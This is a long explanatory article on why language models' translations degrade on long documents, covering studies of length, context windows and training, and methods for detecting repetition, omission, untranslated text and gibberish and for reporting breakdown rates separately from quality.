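Some talks are harder to translate than others, so the researchers used paired tests. They compared each talk's score at one length with its score at the next shorter length, then checked whether the average difference could be due to chance. TowerBase lost 3.4 points between 768 and 1,024 tokens, 4.7 between 1,200 and 1,600, and 5.9 between the last two lengths. Its other losses were too small to be statistically significant. With a few exceptions, neither model translated longer pieces better than shorter ones, whether tuned or not.

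### Scores that hide the decline

A common score, d-BLEU, can fail to show the decline at all. Peng and colleagues found that it stayed roughly level while the translations got worse. d-BLEU treats each talk as one long segment and pools the matching phrases from all talks. In a long segment, a phrase such as "in the same year" counts as a match even if it appears in the wrong sentence, and such accidental matches become more likely as the segment grows.

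The researchers therefore used ds-BLEU, the score in the table, which also treats each talk as one segment but scores the talks separately and averages the results. Misplaced phrases still raise the score, but every talk has the same weight, so a collapse in a short talk lowers the average as much as one in a long talk. With pooled counts, the longest talk from 2014 (4,116 tokens) would weigh about four times as much as the shortest (995 tokens). In the comparison, ds-BLEU fell whenever ordinary sentence-level BLEU did.

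An earlier paper grouped its test texts by length and plotted a BLEU score for each group. The chart made quality seem to rise with length up to a point, but the groups contained different texts, so their scores were not comparable.

As a check, the researchers also used COMET, which scores single sentences, so software must first match each translated sentence to its source. TowerBase's COMET score on the 2014 talks fell from 84 at the shortest setting to 52 at the longest. At 256 tokens, COMET had already dropped to 80, while ds-BLEU had risen slightly. Sentence-matching errors may explain part of that early drop.

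### The end of the document and the edge of the window

Most of the loss in translation quality occurred near the end of the longest pieces. A sentence from late in a talk might come 1,900 tokens into a 2,048-token piece but only 100 tokens into a 256-token piece, so Peng and colleagues could compare translations of the same sentence at seven different positions. The translation was almost always better when the sentence came earlier in the piece. TowerBase's score fell by 26.3 COMET points with the move to the last position, and by no more than 4.9 with any earlier move.

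A likely reason for the sudden drop is that the source and its translation together exceeded TowerBase's 4,096-token window. The French versions of the 2014 talks have about 26% more tokens than the English, so a full 2,048-token piece and its translation need about 4,600 tokens. The model would reach the limit about four-fifths of the way through the translation and write the rest at positions it had not been trained on.

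These counts come from NLLB's tokeniser. Llama 2's tokeniser has a much smaller vocabulary and probably splits the same text into more tokens. If so, the overrun would begin even earlier. But many pieces at this setting were shorter than the maximum. Together, a piece and its reference translation averaged about 3,200 tokens, so the overrun can't have affected all of them.

The fine-tuned version of TowerBase supports this explanation. It was tuned on texts of at most 1,024 source tokens, yet it still scored 41.6 at 1,600 tokens, where even a full piece and its translation fit in the window at about 3,600 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, its score dropped to 34.4 and the share of outputs with long repeats rose from 23% to 59%. Tuning on longer talks would probably not have prevented this, because the model needed a larger window. But the untuned model's decline from 44.0 to 33.3 between 256 and 1,600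 tokens must have another cause.

### Models that learned from short texts

The cause is mostly a lack of training on translating long texts. Fine-tuning on talks raised TowerBase's score at 1,600 tokens from 33.3 to 41.6 and roughly halved the share of outputs with long repeats, without changing its context window. The tuned model still scored almost five points lower at 1,600 tokens than on single sentences.

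Peng and colleagues tested whether NLLB needed practice with long texts or only with high position numbers. They cut the same training talks in two ways. One set had few pieces near the 1,024-token maximum, and the other had a more even mix of lengths. On 1,024-token pieces, the model tuned on the more even mix scored 12.2 points higher.

They also tried a method called unifPE on the training set with few long texts. Normally, every training text starts at the first position, so low position numbers are common and high ones are rare. UnifPE starts each text at a randomly shifted position, chosen so that all positions up to a maximum are equally common. This raised scores by 7.8 points at 1,024 tokens, almost two-thirds of the gain from the even mix. Training on high position numbers therefore helped NLLB substantially, but training on real long texts helped more. Even with unifPE, scores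 remained far below those for single sentences.

UnifPE did not significantly improve TowerBase. This is expected with RoPE, which depends on the distances between tokens, because unifPE shifts the whole text and leaves those distances unchanged. The result is therefore not evidence against An and colleagues' view that models see too few long distances in training.

Other models broke down on texts far shorter than their context windows. In *AFRIDOC-MT*, Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025) presented 605 English health and technology articles with professional translations into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Zulu. They had models translate the articles one sentence at a time and ten sentences at a time, then scored the reassembled documents. Ten sentences of the health articles come to about 216 English words.

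The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on their data. LLaMAX3 is a version of Llama 3 with extra training in more than 100 languages, and Llama 3.1 has a much larger context window. The scores below are d-chrF (chrF computed over a whole document) for the health articles, averaged over translation into and out of English.

| Model | One sentence at a time | Ten sentences at a time |
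|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3, general instruction version | 54.9 | 30.4 |
| LLaMAX3, tuned on single sentences | 64.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaMAX3, tuned on ten-sentence texts | – | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1, general instruction version | 46.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned on single sentences | 63.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned on ten-sentence texts | – | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63.5 | 64.4 |

Tuning LLaMAX3 on ten-sentence texts doubled its score on such texts compared with tuning it on single sentences. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, despite its context window of 128,000 tokens. The low scores after single-sentence tuning therefore came from the length of the training texts, not from too small a context window.

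The general version of LLaMAX3 already had this weakness before it was tuned on single sentences, averaging only 30.4 on ten-sentence texts. The average obscures the tuning's opposite effects on the two translation directions. On ten-sentence texts, tuning raised the score for translation into the African languages from 22.7 to 32.6 but lowered the score for translation into English from 38.1 to 27.5. The score for translating single sentences into English rose by three points, so a developer who tested only single sentences would have missed the decline on longer texts.

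GPT-4o translated shorter and longer inputs about equally well, so longer input does not always lower quality. The older GPT-3.5 kept its quality in Swahili, but its score fell from 44.3 to 23.1 in Hausa, where it was weaker to begin with. Native speakers who read the outputs found that GPT-3.5 often repeated words and phrases in every African language except Swahili. A model's skill in a language seems to affect how well it handles longer input.

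Human ratings confirmed the main result. Three people per language rated translations of health texts into the five African languages on a scale from 0 to 100. The LLaMAX3 model tuned on single sentences averaged 63 when it translated one sentence at a time and 38 when it translated ten at once. The version tuned on ten-sentence texts averaged 58 when it translated ten at once. Recovery was weakest in Amharic, where that version scored only 38.5, against 64.5 for sentence-by-sentence translation. The raters agreed only moderately, but the differences are large.

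GPT-4o was a poor judge of the same translations. It counted fewer content errors in the ten-sentence outputs of the sentence-tuned model (9.0 on average) than in those of the model tuned on ten sentences (11.0), which people clearly preferred. When the input to GPT-3.5 grew to ten sentences, the number of errors GPT-4o counted in its Zulu translations fell from 20.9 to 10.1, but the human rating also fell, from 9.2 to 3.1. A translation that leaves things out or repeats itself may contain fewer distinct errors to list. On average, GPT-4o rated the sentence-tuned model's ten-sentence outputs lowest for fluency, as people did, but it rated the model tuned on ten sentences above sentence-by-sentence translation, which people rated higher. Alabi and colleagues found GPT-4o's judgments too inconsistent to rely on.

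### Long inputs, short outputs

A long input can cause trouble even when the model has to write only one sentence. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) put sample text in the context, from 128 tokens to nearly the whole window, and then asked for the translation of a single sentence. They paired Javanese and Sundanese with English and Indonesian. The two models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, had 7 and 8 billion parameters and windows of up to a million tokens.

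At first, adding more samples raised COMET scores by 0.05 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, with most of the gain coming by about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Quality dropped when the samples filled between half and all of the context window, and the Qwen model did worse with some kinds of sample text than with no samples. Near the limit, Qwen's average output length also jumped, while Nemotron's rose less.

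The correct output in this test was one sentence, so errors building up over a long translation can't have started the problem. The model may have lost track of the request among the samples, or attention may have become too thinly spread, as Salim and colleagues suggest. The jump was largest when the samples were sentences paired with their translations, so the Qwen model may have continued the list instead of stopping after one answer. A weakness left by extending the window could produce the same results, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right. In practice, the useful part of these million-token windows was less than a tenth of their length.

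### How far newer models get

The models in the TED experiment were already dated when Peng and colleagues published it in June 2025. More capable models can translate short documents in one pass with almost no loss. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) studied French translations of about 6,000 sentences from 203 English Wikipedia articles. Two large models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, had translated whole articles at once.

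For each sentence, the researchers counted the tokens the model had processed before translating it, including the prompt, any written reasoning and its own earlier output. They measured how strongly this count correlated with translation quality. To account for differences in sentence difficulty, they compared each translation with those of models that work one sentence at a time. Quality declined with position, but no correlation was stronger than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. At that strength, the later of two randomly chosen sentences has the worse translation about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if position had no effect.

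Marmonier and colleagues conclude that position makes a negligible difference in practice for current models. This is sound for short encyclopedia articles in an easy language pair, but the articles average only about 30 sentences, far fewer than in a TED talk. A weak correlation also doesn't rule out a rare collapse. If the last 2% of sentences had failed completely and the rest had shown no trend, the correlation would still be only about 0.04. Average quality is better evidence that such collapses were not common. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.895 on COMET when it translated whole articles and 0.898 when it translated sentence by sentence with a little context.

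Single-pass translation also works reasonably well for a long chapter. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro translate the openings of 16 novels, about 8,000 words each, into English. In one condition, the model translated the whole opening in a single call, then revised its draft. In another, it translated chunks of about 1,000 tokens, then revised the combined text. A fifth version came from a more elaborate system of AI agents that also worked in chunks.

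Six readers, five of them members of the research team, chose their favourite of the five versions of each opening. Gemini's single-pass version won four times and its chunked version three times. GPT-5.4's single-pass version won once and its chunked version three times. The researchers call GPT-5.4's single-pass result a clear outlier, but a version as good as the others would do that badly about 14% of the time by chance. The single-pass versions had evidently not collapsed, although the revision step could have repaired some omissions. The main part of the study, in which 15 avid readers mostly preferred human translations, used the agents' chunked version, so it did not test single-pass translation.

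At greater lengths, many models still fail. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which even strong commercial models left out significant amounts of content when translating very long documents. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test, in *Index-Translate*. They gave seven models continuous book passages of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, counted in the Chinese text, and asked for a complete translation in one generation.

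To score the results, they aligned each translation with its source and gave a COMET score to each matched block of text. Blocks without a match got zero, so missing text lowers the score heavily. These are the scores for one set of Chinese web novels translated into English:

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-NativeLong 9B | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.738 |
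| Index-NativeLong 2B | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.651 | 0.604 | 0.546 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.793 | 0.796 | 0.792 | 0.602 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.683 | 0.494 |
| North-Small-Translate | 0.795 | 0.791 | 0.731 | 0.527 | 0.235 |
| Hy-MT2 30B | 0.754 | 0.457 | 0.162 | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| Hy-MT2 7B | 0.733 | 0.287 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The models scored similarly at 4,000 tokens, so a test at that length would reveal little about how they handle longer documents. Qwen3.8 Flash lost 38% of its score between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens. The score would fall by the same amount if 38% of the blocks had no match and the quality of the translated parts stayed the same. In practice, the model left some sentences unfinished and some text in the source language. Of the translation specialists, the Hy-MT2 models sometimes stopped after a short fragment, and North-Small-Translate could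 repeat itself endlessly.

The decline came later for English non-fiction and literature translated into Chinese. Qwen3.8 Flash still scored 0.858 at 32,000 tokens but dropped to 0.576 at 64,000. GLM-5.3-Flash scored between 0.848 and 0.905, with 0.887 at 64,000 tokens, but its averages exclude some requests that it refused.

The researchers trained Index-NativeLong specifically to translate long documents. They also used these test sets while developing it, so its lead may be somewhat inflated. The test passages came from only 23 books, and a single collapsed translation can lower an average noticeably. The comparison leaves out the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers excluded Gemini 3.8 Flash because its output limit of about 65,000 tokens was below the 128,000 they reserved for the longest passages. It is therefore unclear how well the strongest current models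 would translate a whole book in one pass.

When a model does keep going, translating everything at once can make the result more consistent. In one novel, Index-NativeLong 9B called a character "Wang Fei" throughout when it translated the whole passage. When it worked in chunks with an automatic glossary, it called the same character "Instructor Wangfei", then "the Dean", then "the Queen Consort". This example was selected from three documents, so it shows the kind of benefit to expect but not how common it is. Such an improvement in consistency would barely change scores such as BLEU and COMET.

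### Telling short tuning from a badly extended window

The failures in the book test probably have more than one cause. North-Small-Translate supports inputs and outputs of up to 16,000 tokens, and Li and colleagues used an experimental extension to run it beyond that. On a second set of web novels, it did as well at 16,000 tokens as at 4,000, scoring 0.772, but it scored only 0.608 at 32,000 and 0.220 at 64,000. A poorly extended window would produce this steep fall just past the supported length and the endless repetition that came with it. Hy-MT2 7B had already lost more than half its score at 8,000 tokens, often because it stopped early. This looks more like the result of training on short answers, as in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. The researchers did not test the cause directly in either case.

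Their experiments with small versions of their own model come closer to separating the two. They started from a 2-billion-parameter model already trained on sequences of 128,000 tokens. They then tuned one copy on translated documents of up to about 16,000 source tokens and another on documents of up to about 64,000. On 4,000-token passages, the copies scored almost the same, 0.791 and 0.793. On 32,000-token passages, the copy tuned on shorter documents scored 0.626 and the other 0.805. Training on long contexts was evidently not enough, and the model also needed examples of long translations.

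These figures come from separate studies that may have used different passages, and some are erratic. At 16,000 tokens, for example, the copy tuned on longer documents scored 0.678, lower than the other copy's 0.732. But the gap of 0.18 at 32,000 tokens is large, and a version of the model without position encoding showed a similar gap, 0.663 against 0.792. Unfamiliar RoPE angles can't explain that second gap, because that version doesn't use RoPE.

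The earlier training on long sequences also helped. The researchers compared models trained on sequences of 4,000 or 128,000 tokens and then given the same tuning on short documents. The longer sequences raised the average score from 0.667 to 0.720 with RoPE and from 0.674 to 0.723 without position encoding. Since the gains were nearly equal, most of the benefit probably came from practice at using distant text rather than from adapting to RoPE's rotations at long range.

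## How are repetition, gibberish and missing text detected?

Each kind of breakdown needs its own check. Counting repeated phrases finds loops, comparing lengths finds missing text, and identifying the language finds passages the model left untranslated. Gibberish is the hardest to catch automatically. Every check needs a threshold, and a threshold that works for English news may raise false alarms for songs, lists or Chinese text.

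### Four outputs with the same beginning

Suppose a human reference translation has 1,000 words. A model writes 400 words of normal text and then repeats a 20-word phrase 30 times, until it hits its token limit. Its output also has 1,000 words, so a length check doesn't detect the repetition.

Counting repeated word sequences does detect the loop. A text of 1,000 words contains 997 overlapping four-word sequences (words 1 to 4, words 2 to 5, and so on). If the normal part has no repeats, 400 different sequences start in it, and the loop adds only 20 more, however long it runs. The remaining 577, or 58% of the total, are repeats.

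Suppose three other outputs begin with the same 400 words. One stops there, one continues with 600 words of the German source, and one continues with 600 English words in random order.

| Check | Loop | Early stop | Untranslated text | Word salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length compared with the reference | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Four-word sequences that are repeats | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Words in the wrong language | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
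| Hit the token limit | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the length check catches the early stop, and only the language check catches the untranslated text. The word salad passes all four.

### Counting repeated phrases

A run of n consecutive words or tokens is called an n-gram. The usual measure of repetition is

repeat share = 1 − (number of different n-grams)/(total number of n-grams),

most often with n = 4. Thresholds vary. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which turns a model's internal activity into text, flags an output at a share of 0.5, provided it has at least eight four-grams. The speech researchers behind *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* used 0.30 within windows of 32 words. In their example at that level, the same phrase occurred three times in one window.

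Ordinary text also repeats itself. In *Towards Green Text Generation* (2026), the average share of repeated four-grams in generated texts was 12.1% for legal material, 21.2% for medical and 29.6% for general. A threshold of 30% for whole texts would be almost equal to the general average. Longer sequences recur much less often by chance. *REER-PT* (2026) found that only 0.6% of the 13-word sequences in its source documents were repeats.

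A strict rule detects looping late, however. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times, so a 20-token phrase would have to occur 21 times to qualify.

Measuring repetition over a whole document can also hide a loop near its end. If only the last 400 words of a 10,000-word translation are a loop, the repeat share is about 4%, well below the normal level for legal text. Measuring short windows avoids this, but a window that is too short misses loops of long sentences. A 32-word window contains 29 four-grams. If a 20-word phrase is looping, 9 of them are repeats (31%), which just passes the 0.30 threshold. If a 25-word sentence is looping, only 4 are repeats (14%), so the check would never flag it. For translation, the window should be several times as long as the longest sentence the model might repeat.

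Translation researchers can also compare the output with the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a rule that counts how often the most frequent four-gram appears in each text. It flags the translation if that count is at least 2 higher than the source's and the translation is also among the worst 1% by quality. *SALTED* (2022) uses two-word sequences instead, and the translation's top count must exceed 10 and be more than 4 above the source's.

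The four-gram rule rarely gives false alarms on single sentences. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports perfect precision on human-labelled data, meaning every translation the rule flagged was repetitive. Precision doesn't measure how many repetitive translations the rule missed. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) applied the rule to language models and found that 60% to 80% of their hallucinated translations were repetitive.

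A margin of 2 is probably too small for a long document. An English translation of a German report might use "at the end of" a dozen times, while no German four-gram occurs more than five times. The margin should therefore grow with the length of the text.

### Longest repeated passage and compression

Another check finds the longest passage that occurs at least twice. In the looping example, this passage is 580 words, because words 401 to 980 are identical to words 421 to 1,000. If the two copies are not allowed to overlap, it is 300 words. Both figures are far above normal, but researchers need to state whether they allow overlap.

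No single limit on repeat length works for texts of all sizes. According to earlier work cited in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), the longest repeat in a random sequence grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length, and in natural language it grows faster. A limit chosen for 1,000-word texts will therefore give more false alarms on books. A novel that quotes a character's letter twice can also trigger this check.

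Compression measures repetition across the whole text. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a low ratio means a lot of repetition. In the LoopGuard experiments, Xu and colleagues combined this ratio with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different tokens divided by the total number. They counted an output as a loop if its compression ratio was at most 0.12, its type-token ratio was at most 0.2 and it had at least 2,480 of the permitted 2,500 tokens. Average compression ratios were between 0.04 and 0.11 without LoopGuard and between 0.21 and 0.31 with it.

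This rule might still miss the looping example. Its 400 normal words are about 2,400 bytes, which a compressor might reduce to 1,200. The loop adds 3,600 bytes to the original but perhaps only 100 to the compressed file. The ratio is then about 0.22, well above the threshold. A window helps here too, which is why LoopGuard's online monitor checks only the last 256 tokens.

The type-token ratio has a different weakness. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. In *APEX-VW* (2026), a set of seven healthcare texts with 42,108 words in total, the ratio ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 for individual texts and was 0.09 for the whole set. A threshold of 0.2 would flag some of these ordinary texts as repetitive. Ratios are comparable only between texts or windows of the same length.

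A check for low compression ratios (compressed size divided by original size) can't detect word salad. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that random text compressed less than either human or model-written text, so an upper limit on the ratio might catch it. The paper also found that model-written text compresses more than human text, so the normal range should be based on sound machine translations rather than human text.

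### Length, language and the token limit

The length ratio is the number of words in the output divided by the number in the reference. Alabi and colleagues, for example, used limits of 70% and 143%. Evaluators without a reference can compare the output with the source instead if they know the usual ratio for the language pair. Poetry, subtitles and translations with added explanations can raise false alarms.

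Language identification software estimates a text's language, typically from short character sequences. For translation, a useful measure is the share of paragraphs whose most likely language isn't the target language. One label for the whole document is too coarse, because a 10,000-word English translation with 600 words of German would still be labeled English. Names, foreign quotations, very short lines and closely related languages, such as Indonesian and Malay, often cause errors, so several flagged paragraphs in a row are stronger evidence of a language switch than one.

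The simplest check is whether the output hit the token limit without an end-of-text token. It needs no threshold, but it can't distinguish a loop from a good answer that was cut off. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 models on long factual lists with a limit of 1,536 tokens. With reasoning on, 40 of the 26-billion-parameter model's 48 outputs hit the limit, but a separate detector found loops in only 5 of the 48. With reasoning off, 6 hit the limit and 4 looped. The check also misses every output that stops too early.

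### Finding gibberish

A common idea for detecting gibberish is to measure the output's perplexity under a second language model. High perplexity should indicate text that makes no sense. There is no standard threshold, so an evaluator would have to set one above the perplexity of nearly all acceptable translations.

In the speech study, perplexity failed to separate gibberish from readable speech. The researchers scored 2,750 one-minute stretches of output with three outside models, and the scores for the two groups overlapped in all three. Llama 3.1 8B gave a perplexity of 3.1 to a passage beginning "of many of of of of a of" and 47.6 to a sensible greeting. Much of the gibberish consisted of a few short words, which are easy to predict. Perplexity may work better on word salad with a varied vocabulary, but it can also be high for poetry, dialect or unfamiliar names.

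The generating model's uncertainty separated the two groups much better. At each step, the researchers calculated the entropy −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ over all possible next tokens, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. In their examples, entropy was between 0.07 and 0.16 for readable speech and between 3.4 and 6.5 for gibberish. These values probably don't carry over to translation, where a text model often has several good choices for the next word. Speech models also predict padding tokens while they listen, which may be why their normal entropy is so low. Users of many commercial models can't see the full probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

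The main detector was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the transcript of each minute of audio and judged whether it was gibberish. To check its accuracy, eight people listened to 40 clips. Gemini flagged 20 of the 24 clips that most listeners considered gibberish and none of the 16 they considered normal speech.

### The 2024 chapter-translation study

*Towards Chapter-to-Chapter Context-Aware Literary Translation via Large Language Models* (Jin, An and Ma, 2024), an early study of chapter-length translation, shows that repetition loops were common and can easily disappear from the results. Jin, An and Ma collected 160 English novels with professional Chinese translations. They fine-tuned ALMA-7B, a translation model based on Llama 2, to translate the Chinese chapters back into English in chunks of up to 2,048 tokens.

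To find repeats, the software moved a ten-word window along each translation and computed a hash, a short number derived from the text, at each position. Hashes make it quick to check whether the same ten words have appeared before. When two hashes matched, the software compared the words themselves and, if they were the same, deleted everything from the repeat onwards.

This check found repetition in 36.7% of the fine-tuned model's translations of the test chapters. Most of it began in the first half of the output, and texts of more than 1,000 tokens were more likely to repeat. In models not fine-tuned on chapters, repetition was not a problem for single sentences, but it became much more common as the input grew from 512 to 1,024 tokens. It also began earlier when the input was longer.

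Deleting the repeats made the scores look much better:

| Score | With repeats | Repeats deleted |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 16.8 | 23.8 |
| COMET | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| BlonDe, a document-level score | 35.1 | 42.8 |

Deleting the repeated text raises BLEU because looping words match little in the reference, but it doesn't recover any missing text. In the looping example, deletion leaves 420 words, so more than half of the document is still untranslated. If BLEU is calculated over many chapters together, its penalty for short outputs depends on the total length of all the outputs, so long ones can make up for short ones. Jin and colleagues published scores from both before and after deletion. Publishing only the higher scores would have hidden that more than a third of the outputs had repeated themselves.

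Some more recent papers report repetition alongside quality. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Tower model on whole documents. The model's d-BLEU scores were similar on TED talks (25.8) and Chinese novels (25.1), but its n-gram repetition rate was 13.6% on the talks and zero on the novels, a difference the d-BLEU scores alone don't show.

Jin's results also show why a normal average length proves little. Without fine-tuning on chapters, four models translated 63 chapters with an average length of 1,850 tokens, again in chunks of up to 2,048 tokens:

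| Model | Average output in tokens | Share of 1,850 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,765 | 95% | 20.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,780 | 96% | 6.4 |
| ALMA-7B | 2,382 | 129% | 2.7 |
| NLLB 3.3B | 1,254 | 68% | 2.5 |

GPT-4's and Llama 2's translations were almost the same length, yet their BLEU scores differed by a factor of three. ALMA-7B's average length ratio would fall within the 143% limit, although its translations were very poor. An average can also look normal when some outputs stopped early and others ran on, so each output needs its own length ratio.

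### Refrains, lists and different scripts

Some texts repeat passages intentionally. If a song has a ten-word refrain, Jin's rule would delete everything from the refrain's second occurrence onward. Comparing the translation with the source avoids this, since a refrain that occurs eight times in the original should also occur eight times in the translation.

No threshold for the amount of repetition can separate good repetition from bad in every text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured the share of sentences that occurred more than once in human-written Russian documents. The researchers judged the repetition legitimate in a text written for search engines, where the share was 21%, but a defect in a news text where it was only 11%. The arrangement of the repeats can help distinguish the two kinds. Several of the defective news texts contained whole blocks that recurred at a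 constant distance, a pattern also found in loops.

Lists cause the opposite problem, because their changing numbers can prevent a loop from being detected. When asked to name the 88 constellations, one of the Gemma models gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. Each four-gram in that stretch contains a new number, so none is an exact repeat. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore removed the list markers, converted the text to lower case and flagged any four identical lines in a row. That rule would also flag a correct list in which four neighbouring entries all read "none".

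Languages differ in how much one word can express. Turkish *evlerimizden* means "from our houses", so a four-word sequence in Turkish can carry as much content as a much longer one in English. Chinese normally has no spaces between words, so software that splits text at spaces may treat a whole sentence as one word. REER-PT switches to sequences of 13 characters in such cases, but 13 Chinese characters contain far fewer than 13 words. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses repetition to assess web pages, measures the share of a text's characters that repeated phrases cover. This gives long words more weight but still requires splitting the text into words.

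Length ratios depend on the language and the tokeniser. With the Llama tokeniser that Jin's group used, the average chapter of *1984* has 5,800 tokens in English and 10,200 in Chinese. A complete English translation would have 57% as many tokens as its Chinese source, so a fixed lower limit of 70% would reject it. Compression thresholds also depend on the language, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. Setting every threshold from good translations in the same language and genre is safer.

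### Recording when an output fails

Recording where an output fails is more informative than recording only whether it fails. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) detects the start of a loop by looking for a ten-token sequence that occurs at least three times within 100 tokens, at equal intervals. This rule misses loops with a period of more than about 50 tokens. The paper keeps only outputs with at least 50 normal tokens before the repetition.

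The speech study's rule requires two consecutive windows above the threshold, so that a single repeated phrase doesn't count. It records the start of the first window. The 32-word windows start every 16 words. In the looping example, the loop happens to begin at word 401, where one of the windows starts.

Requiring a problem to persist can also hide it. When the speech researchers counted gibberish only if it lasted for three consecutive stretches of speech, one model's failures fell from 36 to 3 out of 40. The model often went silent right after its first minute of gibberish, so it rarely produced three stretches of gibberish in a row.

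Once researchers have recorded where each failure begins, they can plot the share of outputs still intact at each length. Sound translations end at different lengths, so the Kaplan–Meier method, which the speech study used, counts each one as intact until it ends and then removes it from the calculation. Suppose a model translates 100 documents and 10 translations break down within the first 2,000 tokens. Another 40 end properly at 3,000 tokens, and 10 of the remaining 50 break down before 4,000. The estimated share still intact at 4,000 tokens is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. Counting the 80 outputs that never failed would give 80%, because it treats the 40 shorter translations as if they had survived to 4,000 tokens.

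In a translation test, a translation that stops early has to count as a failure at the point where it stops. Otherwise, a model that always stopped after one page would seem never to fail. An output that reaches the token limit without having broken down should leave the calculation without counting as a failure. The method also assumes that documents with short translations are no easier or harder than the others. If short documents are easier, the curve may mix the effects of length and difficulty. Pseudo-documents cut from the same texts reduce this problem.

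### Checking a detector against human judgment

Lazaridis and colleagues tested their detector on 81 outputs. Human reviewers read each text without seeing the detector's result. The first two judgments matched on 69 outputs, and a third was used to settle the other 12. The reviewers found repetition in 44 outputs. The detector flagged 41 outputs, 36 of them correctly, for a precision of 88%. It missed 8 of the 44, so its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 82%.

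Four of the detector's five false alarms came from lines that looked identical because they were empty after the software removed their formatting. The fifth came from a long row of separator characters. All eight cases it missed contained long repeated blocks that varied slightly or exceeded the detector's 40-token limit on the length of a repeated unit. Another detector, Antidoom, had one false alarm but missed 18 cases.

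The researchers chose the 81 outputs partly according to the detector's verdicts, so the 44 positives don't show how common loops are overall. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of duplicated information in documents, gives a formula for correcting an automatic count:

corrected rate = r·c + (1 − r)·m.

Here r is the share of outputs that the detector flags, c is the share of flagged outputs that people confirm as failures, and m is the share of unflagged outputs in which people find a failure. Suppose a detector flags 10% of translations (r = 0.10), and reviewers confirm 90% of those (c = 0.90) and find failures in 2 of 15 unflagged translations (m ≈ 0.133). The corrected rate, rc + (1 − r)m, is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.133, or 21%, about twice the 10% that the detector flagged.

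That estimate is very uncertain, because 2 out of 15 is compatible with a true miss rate from 3.7% to 37.9%. The corrected rate could therefore be between 12% and 43%, even if the other figures are exact. When failures are rare, most outputs are unflagged, so reviewers should read many more than 15 of them.

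## How is a breakdown told apart from an ordinary difference in translation quality?

Evaluators can distinguish breakdowns from ordinary differences in translation quality by reporting how often a model breaks down and, separately, how well it translates when it doesn't. A single average mixes the two. Common metrics also change little when text is missing, and a wrong setting can produce the same bad output as a weak model, so evaluators need to run several checks before attributing a low score on long documents to the model.

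### One average for two problems

Suppose system A breaks down on 2% of documents and averages 84 out of 100 on the rest, while system B breaks down on 10% and averages 86 on the rest. If a broken output scores 30, A's overall average is 0.98 × 84 + 0.02 × 30 = 82.9, and B's is 0.90 × 86 + 0.10 × 30 = 80.4. A's overall average is higher because it breaks down less often, even though B's unbroken translations score higher, and the overall averages alone don't show this. A publisher whose editors read every page might prefer B and rerun the failures, but a service that sends out translations unread would need A.

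The ranking also depends on how the metric scores a broken output, so a lenient metric can reverse the ranking for the same translations. If a broken output scores 61.5 instead of 30, the two systems tie. If it scores 70, B leads by 84.4 to 83.7.

Reporting the breakdown rate and the quality of intact outputs separately solves this problem, provided the quality figures cover only documents that both systems completed. Otherwise, a system can raise its average by failing on hard documents, which then drop out of the calculation. Suppose that 80 of 100 documents are easy and 20 are hard. Both systems complete all the easy documents, but A completes 18 of the hard ones and B only 10. Both score 89 on easy documents and 61.5 on the hard ones they complete, so their intact translations are equally good. Yet A averages about 84 and B about 86, as in the first example. B's lead comes entirely from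 selection bias and disappears on the documents that both completed.

The documents that both systems complete are easier than the full set, so comparing scores on them can't show how well either system handles the hardest texts. This shared set also shrinks as the number of systems grows. If ten systems each fail independently on 10% of documents, all ten complete only about 35% of them. Comparing two systems at a time keeps more of the data.

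Breakdown rates measured on 100 documents are uncertain too. Two failures are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 7%, and 10 failures with a rate between 5.5% and 17%. These ranges overlap, but a paired test is more sensitive than comparing them because both systems translated the same documents. It compares the number of documents on which only A failed with the number on which only B failed. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% to 4% of the time, depending on how many failures the systems share.

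WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, published something close to two-part results in 2025. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the organisers asked language models to translate whole documents. If a model failed to return the full document with its paragraph breaks, they had it translate each paragraph separately. The table shows how much of the data some of the models translated as whole documents.

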